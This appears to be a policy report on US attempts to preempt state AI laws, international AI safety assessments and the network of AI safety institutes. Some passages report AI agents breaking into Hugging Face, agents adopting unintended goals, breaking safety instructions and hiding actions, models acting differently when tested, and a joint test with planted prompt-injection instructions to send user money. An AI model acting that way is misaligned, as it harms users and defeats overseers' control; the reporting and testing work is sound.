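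The surest way to override state AI laws is an act of Congress. Congress can replace state rules with federal ones, or it can impose a moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their rules for some years. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, points out that a moratorium doesn't need a federal standard to replace the state rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, so one party can rarely pass them alone.

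The federal government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway grants from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress must state such conditions clearly and connect them to the purpose of the grant, and the loss can't be so large that states have no real choice. A president who adds conditions to money that Congress has already granted has a weaker legal case, because the spending power belongs to Congress.

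The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, for example because it compels speech or burdens interstate trade too heavily. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states.

A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a rule, but only within the powers Congress has given it. Congress has given no agency general authority over AI.

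### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws they had already passed. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The House passed the bill 215 to 214.

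The sponsors put the moratorium in the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority. Every provision in such a bill must have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on enforcing state laws has hardly any. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on grants, so that a state that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The fund was part of a $42 billion broadband programme, and opponents feared that the wording meant a state could lose its share of the whole programme.

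Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. They objected that Congress would take away the states' power to protect their residents without offering any protection of its own. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was also worried about the moratorium's effect on her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices.

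Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise on 29 June. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, as long as they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. This condition could have negated much of the exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

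The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, and other senators who objected to it might have accepted a federal standard.

### The defence bill

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders tried again that autumn, seeking support for a new ban on enforcing state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered putting the ban in the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea.

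The defence bill reliably becomes law, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans disagreed about preemption. *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, written by Whittaker and published by the think tank Third Way, describes preemption as the party's biggest internal division on technology. Many Republicans in Congress came from states that were writing their own rules for technology companies and did not want to override them. The Institute for Law & AI thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed but expected the issue to return. Scalise gave up the attempt in early December, and the final bill did not preempt state AI laws.

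### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then used the powers he had. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The Attorney General was to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that made models alter truthful answers or that forced companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
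- States with laws on the list were to lose access to broadband money left over after the networks had been paid for, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices would override a state law.
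- White House advisers were to write recommendations for an act of Congress.

FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) includes the deception argument in its summary of the order. Suppose a state requires a company to adjust a model so that it doesn't disadvantage a racial group. If the adjustment makes an answer less accurate, the administration could argue that the company is deceiving its users, that federal law forbids this, and that federal law overrides the state requirement. The argument looks weak because a company that tells users about an adjustment is hardly deceiving them, and an agency's policy statement does not have the force of law.

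The order's exemptions covered child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI. They only limited what the advisers could ask Congress to override, and did not stop the task force from challenging state laws on those subjects.

### What the order has produced

The Attorney General set up the task force in January 2026. The Justice Department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado, and the legislature replaced the disputed act before a court decided whether it was constitutional. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people. xAI had sued first in both cases. The Minnesota filing shows that the department's objections extended well beyond laws on how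 companies build frontier models.

In November the Justice Department created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to deal with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The task force focuses on AI misuse, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The Trump administration has moved slowly against state laws it calls ideological. In July 2026 it issued a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

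Listing onerous state laws does not overturn them, and threatening to withhold grants works only if state legislators give way. They have not given way on frontier models. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after the order, Illinois followed with a similar law, and California kept SB 53 in force. ML Strategies (2026) noted in February that two Republican states, Florida and Texas, were also developing their own AI rules.

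### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with the developers' models. States would keep their general laws against fraud, their powers to protect children, their zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

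The industry wanted much of this. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told ArcaMax before the framework's release that companies needed "one national standard" and that states could still enforce general consumer protection laws. But the framework offered little to members of Congress who wanted safety duties for frontier developers, and the White House needed some of their votes. That spring, Cruz called preemption an important priority of the president's but added, "We'll see where the votes are in Congress" (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

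### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to win those votes by combining preemption with federal duties. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on 4 June 2026 with six sponsors, three from each party. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but still let them regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

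In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The bill would also have overridden California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks.

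Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections too weak to justify overriding the states. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

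### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, drawn from the frontier-model part of the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Its other sponsors, Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, also backed the June draft.

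The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with revenue and spending counted over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
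| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verification organisations. These organisations would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. California sets no such standard. The test is very loose, though, because there is no agreed way to weigh expected medical advances against a small chance of mass deaths.

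The bill also largely fixes the reporting gap in SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of the model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, although the bill's definitions don't specify what counts as loss of control. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models.

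The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. This would have made it harder for the government to shut off Anthropic's models as it did in June, at least if officials had cited an imminent catastrophe.

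### What states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but it has no three-year limit. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. A court might ask whether "new" covers duties that existed before the federal act.

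States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and set rules for their own agencies. Colorado's new law on automated decisions would therefore mostly survive. California's suit against OpenAI could also continue because it relies on general laws.

The drafting would leave two gaps. First, the ban on state incident-reporting rules covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers. A state could therefore be barred from requiring reports from a company that has no federal duty to report. Second, large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, but section 9 has no delayed start, so California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules months before the federal ones began.

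An amendment could easily close both gaps. The bill would also let state attorneys general who opt in receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, although a federal suit over the same violation would pause the state's suit.

### Prospects after the November elections

The House referred the bill to its energy and science committees on the day of its introduction. Subramanyam pushed for a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. At the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure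 Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

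The Democrats who will write the next bill want to require more of developers. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Some of the industry also wants Congress to act. Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the incoming majority for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

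Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for light regulation, since Trump would not sign a heavier bill. The most plausible deal is still to trade preemption for federal duties, because Republicans and much of the industry want preemption and Democrats want federal duties. That deal seems unlikely before 2027, and preemption would probably now require more federal duties in exchange than before.

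### One national standard or fifty state ones

Supporters of a national standard argue that developers train one model and offer it everywhere, so a strict rule in one large state can determine what people get in all the others. Adam Thierer, who favours preemption, made this point with Kevin Frazier in "No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy", an article listed in Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. Conflicting rules also add legal costs, which small companies are least able to afford. Some Democrats agree that Congress should set the rules. Representative Ted Lieu of California asked the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress (Axios, *AI+ Government*).

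The federal government also has practical advantages that no state has: intelligence about foreign threats and a laboratory that already tests frontier models.

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act and has not. Carson argues that states have protected families from technology companies for two decades. States can also try different rules and learn from the results, as the dispute over SB 53's definition of an incident has shown. If Congress acts, it could set a minimum and let states go further. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model for this.

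A federal minimum would protect people better but would not give companies the single set of rules they want. For most uses of AI, that drawback seems acceptable, since a state has good reason to decide how its landlords and employers may use software. But frontier development involves a few companies and dangers that cross state borders, so a single strong federal law would make more sense there than several similar state ones.

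That is an argument for passing such a law, however, and the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have suspended state rules without one. Waiting also puts little burden on frontier developers as long as the state laws are so similar. The case for leaving the state laws alone is stronger until Congress has adopted duties at least as strong and put them into effect.

### What has protected the state laws

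State AI laws have survived mainly because their opponents lacked the votes in Congress to override them. Under the Constitution, Trump could not cancel the laws himself, so he needed a majority in Congress, and usually 60 senators. The Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025. Party leaders dropped the attempt to override the laws through the defence bill when they lacked support, and the 2026 bills stalled as the elections approached.

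Delay has helped California in particular, because each month without a federal law has given the companies covered by SB 53 more time to make compliance routine. Delay did not help Colorado's act, and the legal limits on the president offered it no protection from the state's own legislature.

The protection is weakest for the frontier laws. If 60 senators accept a bargain like the FRONTIER Act and the president signs it, California and New York will have few arguments against it in court, because Congress clearly has the power to regulate a product sold in every state.

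## International scientific assessments of AI

The president has even less power over the International AI Safety Report than over California's laws, because the British government commissioned the report and runs its secretariat. The United States helped launch it in 2023 and still had a nominee on its advisory panel in July 2025. The United States declined to back the second edition, which still came out on 3 February 2026. On 12 February, the United States voted against appointing the members of a new UN panel that does similar work.

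### How the International AI Safety Report works

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the countries present, including the United States and China, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most capable AI models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research and pointing out gaps, with no new research or policy recommendations. The UK chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. He is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

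Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio picks the writers, sets the scope and has the final say on wording. Each government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

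The British government said in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* that it had drawn on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas no government can veto a sentence of the AI report. This makes the AI report faster to write and harder to weaken, but governments can more easily disown a text they have not approved.

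The best example so far of a recorded disagreement came from Ireland. Its nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, thought the interim report of May 2024 was "excessively negative" and worried that its tone would reduce the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted future editions to cover human rights assessments. Bengio printed both objections at the back of the report, and Ireland stayed on the panel.

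The British government funds the secretariat through its AI institute, which shares the work with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. In January 2025 the UK agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found it a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). A year later the secretariat was still in London and Montreal.

### The editions and the American role in each

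The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had 75 contributors. The American nominee was Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department. Bengio kept AI companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, but let them and civil society groups review later editions.

The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), appeared on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office, with 96 contributors. It still listed Khan as the American nominee, but the writing had finished on 5 December 2024, so his listing shows the Biden administration's view of the project. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* named the United States among the countries behind the report. Two weeks later, the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, for which the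 report had been prepared.

The report was already somewhat out of date when it appeared. After the writers finished, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which beat every earlier model on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments. By October 2025 he and his lead writers had concluded that a yearly report was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, and they began to publish shorter updates. According to the second update, published in November (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

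The new American administration did not leave the panel immediately. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated on 4 July 2025, names Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer who worked on AI and technology, as the American nominee. Australia and the Philippines were "awaiting nomination" at the time, so a government could leave its seat empty.

Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the second International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the final version. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced the report, which had more than 100 contributors. The list of countries with nominees on the panel in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) matches the January 2025 list, except that the United States is missing.

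The US government's reasons are unclear. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before, so it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. The report's content is a less convincing explanation, because Bengio had narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The remaining topics were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the US government's own CAISI was testing for, as well as loss of control and the effects on jobs and human autonomy. If the United States objected to the content, its nominee could have recorded a dissent, as Ireland's had.

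The US refusal to back the report had little effect on who worked on it. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. Every edition has a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of any government, so backing it would not have committed the US government to the findings.

### How the finding on cyberattacks changed

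The report's treatment of cyberattacks suggests that it still updates its conclusions and has not softened them to please a government.

In May 2024, the executive summary listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks that "could emerge" as models improved, and said researchers disagreed about how likely this was. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported more evidence of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks. AI companies' security analyses indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in their operations.

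The two statements aren't about quite the same thing. The first was partly about large-scale harm in the future, and attackers can use AI tools without causing harm on that scale. The later evidence also came largely from AI companies, which see misuse of their own products but may have commercial reasons for choosing which cases to publicise. Even so, the assessments in both years did what the Bletchley countries had asked for. They summarised the research, stated how certain it was, and changed the conclusion when the evidence changed. They did this after the American government had become much less interested in international work on safety.

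The International AI Safety Report therefore counts as having survived. Its scope is narrower and it has lost one important backer, but its function and purpose have not changed. It also kept the word "safety" in its title, which the Commerce Department had removed from the name of its own testing office.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. The same resolution set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, though it objected to another text that day. According to the UN record, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it.

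The United States took a harder line when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN account of the meeting. She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

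The members were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's candidate, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

| Date | Event | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
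| November 2023 | Bletchley summit agrees to a scientific report | Agreed to support it |
| May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | Had a Commerce Department nominee on the panel |
| January 2025 | First full report | Same nominee; the drafting had ended under Biden |
| July 2025 | Panel for the second report | Had a new Commerce Department nominee |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating the scientific panel | Joined the consensus |
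| February 2026 | Second full report | Commented on drafts, declined to back the final text |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel's members | Forced a vote and voted no |

The United States has described the panel as an attempt to regulate AI, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate to assess evidence on non-military uses of AI in "non-prescriptive" reports. The objection makes more sense when applied to the Global Dialogue, where other governments could use those reports to argue for international rules that the United States doesn't want.

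The UN panel differs from Bengio's report mainly in membership and scope. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American vote did not keep Americans off the panel, since the UN's *Panel Members* includes Vipin Kumar, an American computer scientist at the University of Minnesota. UN staff provide the secretariat but have no power to approve the findings. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

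Both projects depend heavily on Yoshua Bengio, who has strong public views. On 23 September 2026 he told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI agents and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A government that disagrees could reasonably ask whether he can be a neutral chair. The mix of contributors offers some protection, since the second International AI Safety Report included contributions from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of forecasts that superintelligence will soon remake society, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could threaten human survival.

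### What the UN panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed and in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the next week. The report covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get clear evidence too late. The second International AI Safety Report had described much the same dilemma five months earlier.

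According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters report, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Over the twelve months between annual reports, that would mean growth by a factor of between

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

An annual assessment will therefore describe systems several times weaker than those in use when the next assessment appears. The panel plans to publish short briefs on urgent subjects between assessments, similar to the updates from Bengio's team.

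The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. All three had now occurred in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned against treating the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

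Salvaggio (2026) questioned the panel's neutrality in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He objected that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, although the same report blames most harm on design and deployment decisions. He expects governments to copy the definition and so also fail to hold anyone responsible. His warning about how such documents gain influence is fair, because the definition of AI in the EU's binding AI Act closely follows an earlier non-binding one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

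### Whether anyone acts on the assessments

The easiest official uses to document are modest. Governments have presented the International AI Safety Report at their summits, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page republishes its findings for policymakers. Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) described the 2025 edition in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The UN panel has a more formal audience. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). None of these uses is a law or a regulator's decision that relies on a particular finding.

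Influence through people is harder to trace but may matter more. Scott Singer, one of the second report's writers, also co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 study of California's SB 53. The study and the report both discuss the risks of acting too early or too late, so lawmakers who read only the study would still encounter that argument. The UN's brief on the break-in came out eight days before the White House accord on the same problem, but this is weak evidence of influence because the incidents had been in the news for two months.

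A sceptic would say that the assessments have lasted because they are not binding. They cost companies almost nothing, so no industry lobbies to abolish them, and governments can ignore findings they dislike. On this view, their survival is weak evidence of how durable AI governance is.

Defenders of scientific assessments usually argue that they supply evidence for others to act on. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points to climate change and biodiversity, where assessments helped to bring about collective action. He adds that governments have to accept the process as legitimate and scientists have to be free of political pressure. Bodies that fail to balance the two lose their authority. But decades of respected climate assessments have not stopped the United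 States from leaving the Paris climate agreement twice.

Weak legal force made the international assessments easier to keep, but the US government still opposed a UN panel with no power to bind anyone. Who controls an assessment seems to matter more than its legal force. The British government and the UN General Assembly could carry on without American consent, whereas the US Commerce Department could have closed its own testing office at any time.

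The reply is still unproven for AI, but it is early, because the first full report is less than two years old and climate scientists waited much longer for a treaty with national targets. The larger danger for now is a shortage of evidence to assess. Both bodies depend on what companies, researchers and testing offices publish, and the second International AI Safety Report warned that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The Commerce Department's testing office tests unreleased American models but publishes few of the results. The United States could weaken the assessments more by keeping such results private than it did by withdrawing its name.

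## The international network of AI safety institutes

The United States played a much larger part in the international network of AI safety institutes than in either scientific assessment. It launched the network, hosted the first meeting and became the first chair. The network still operates, but Britain now coordinates it and its name no longer includes the word "safety". The American office is still a member.

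### From Seoul to San Francisco

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany also signed and might have joined, but the United States announced in September that Kenya would be the last initial member. The other nine initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

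The members met in San Francisco that November. In their *Mission statement* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations. The network has no power over companies or its own members. The members planned to work together on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing what they learned with countries at every stage of development. They also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including reproducibility.

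The only money announced was for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. The headline figure was "more than $11 million". The pledges listed in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* add up to that if one counts a single year of the Australian and Korean money (in millions of dollars):

3.8 (United States) + 1.42 (Australia) + 1.8 (South Korea) + 3 (Knight Foundation) + 1 (AI Safety Fund) + 0.25 (Omidyar Network) = 11.27

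The American pledge was the largest for that year, but only part of it was for this research. It was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. South Korea promised its $1.8 million annually for four years, nearly twice the American pledge in total.

### One model, three scores

Just before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same results. Their results differed. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test and 89.9% in the Singaporean institute's.

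The three teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write while reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with the British score of 94.8%.

A reading test produced a wider gap. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, because the American team had told it to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* concludes that the purpose of a test should determine how much effort testers put into getting the best out of a model. This matters for any company framework or law that relies on a capability threshold, because a model could be above the threshold in one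 laboratory and below it in another even when both do competent work.

In Paris in February 2025, the network presented a second exercise, which tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) doesn't list the United States as a participant. This is weak evidence of a change in American policy, because Trump had been in office for only three weeks and the exercise was probably planned before then.

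The second exercise also drew criticism from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which classes Kenya's part in it as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but Singapore built the tools and ran the models, and the records show no right for Kenya to repeat the evaluation. The complaint is fair, because the network had promised to include countries at every stage of development. Kenya contributed more to the next exercise, for which it wrote its own tasks.

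### The joint test of AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the network's largest up to then and tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. All nine members other than the United States took part. Japan's AI Safety Institute counts ten countries in the joint tests, which would be right if it includes the United States for its work on the first exercise.

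Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants took most of the tasks from public benchmarks and translated them from English into eight languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. This produced 156 tasks in each of nine languages, or about 1,400 in all. The tools were simulated, so no real money was taken when an agent agreed to steal.

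There were three kinds of task:

- **A harmful request**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- **A harmless request with a trap in it.** A file that the agent had to read might contain an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the task and ignored or refused the instruction.
- **A harmless request that was easy to mishandle.** An agent asked to post some tweets might find a password in one of them. It passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do.

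The participants tested two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). People graded every result. The participants also had two other models grade the results, to test whether AI could replace the human graders.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate across languages | 46% | 23% |
| Best language | 57% | 35% |
| Worst language | 33% | 14% |

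In the second exercise, where models only answered questions, the best pass rates had been around 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for conversation work less well when a model can take actions. Overall, the models did slightly better in English than in the other languages, though this wasn't true for both models or for every kind of task.

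The pass rates are an imperfect measure of safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some cases, if it couldn't work the tools, and agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Some failures therefore reflected incompetence or excessive caution rather than danger. Some agents also passed only because they copied the planted instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as a command. A more capable agent might have understood it and obeyed.

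A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and applied for a Social Security number with it, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Testers can't easily tell what such an agent would do if it thought the request was real.

The AI graders were not good enough to work alone. One disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, usually because the AI was more lenient. For example, when an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure but some AI graders passed it. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, also warn against reading much into small differences, because they ran each combination of model and language only once and a gap of two percentage points is about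 three tasks.

Britain led the other half of the exercise, which covered hacking. British, Australian and EU testers gave two open-weight models standard hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and varied the conditions. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance and barely affected the other's. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* acknowledges that the scores may understate what the models could do, because faults in the test machines turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. These are useful lessons about measurement, but they give a government little evidence about whether a particular frontier model is safe.

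### The new name

American representatives attended the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The department does not list Kenya among those present. In December 2025 CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, hosted the members in San Diego. There the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

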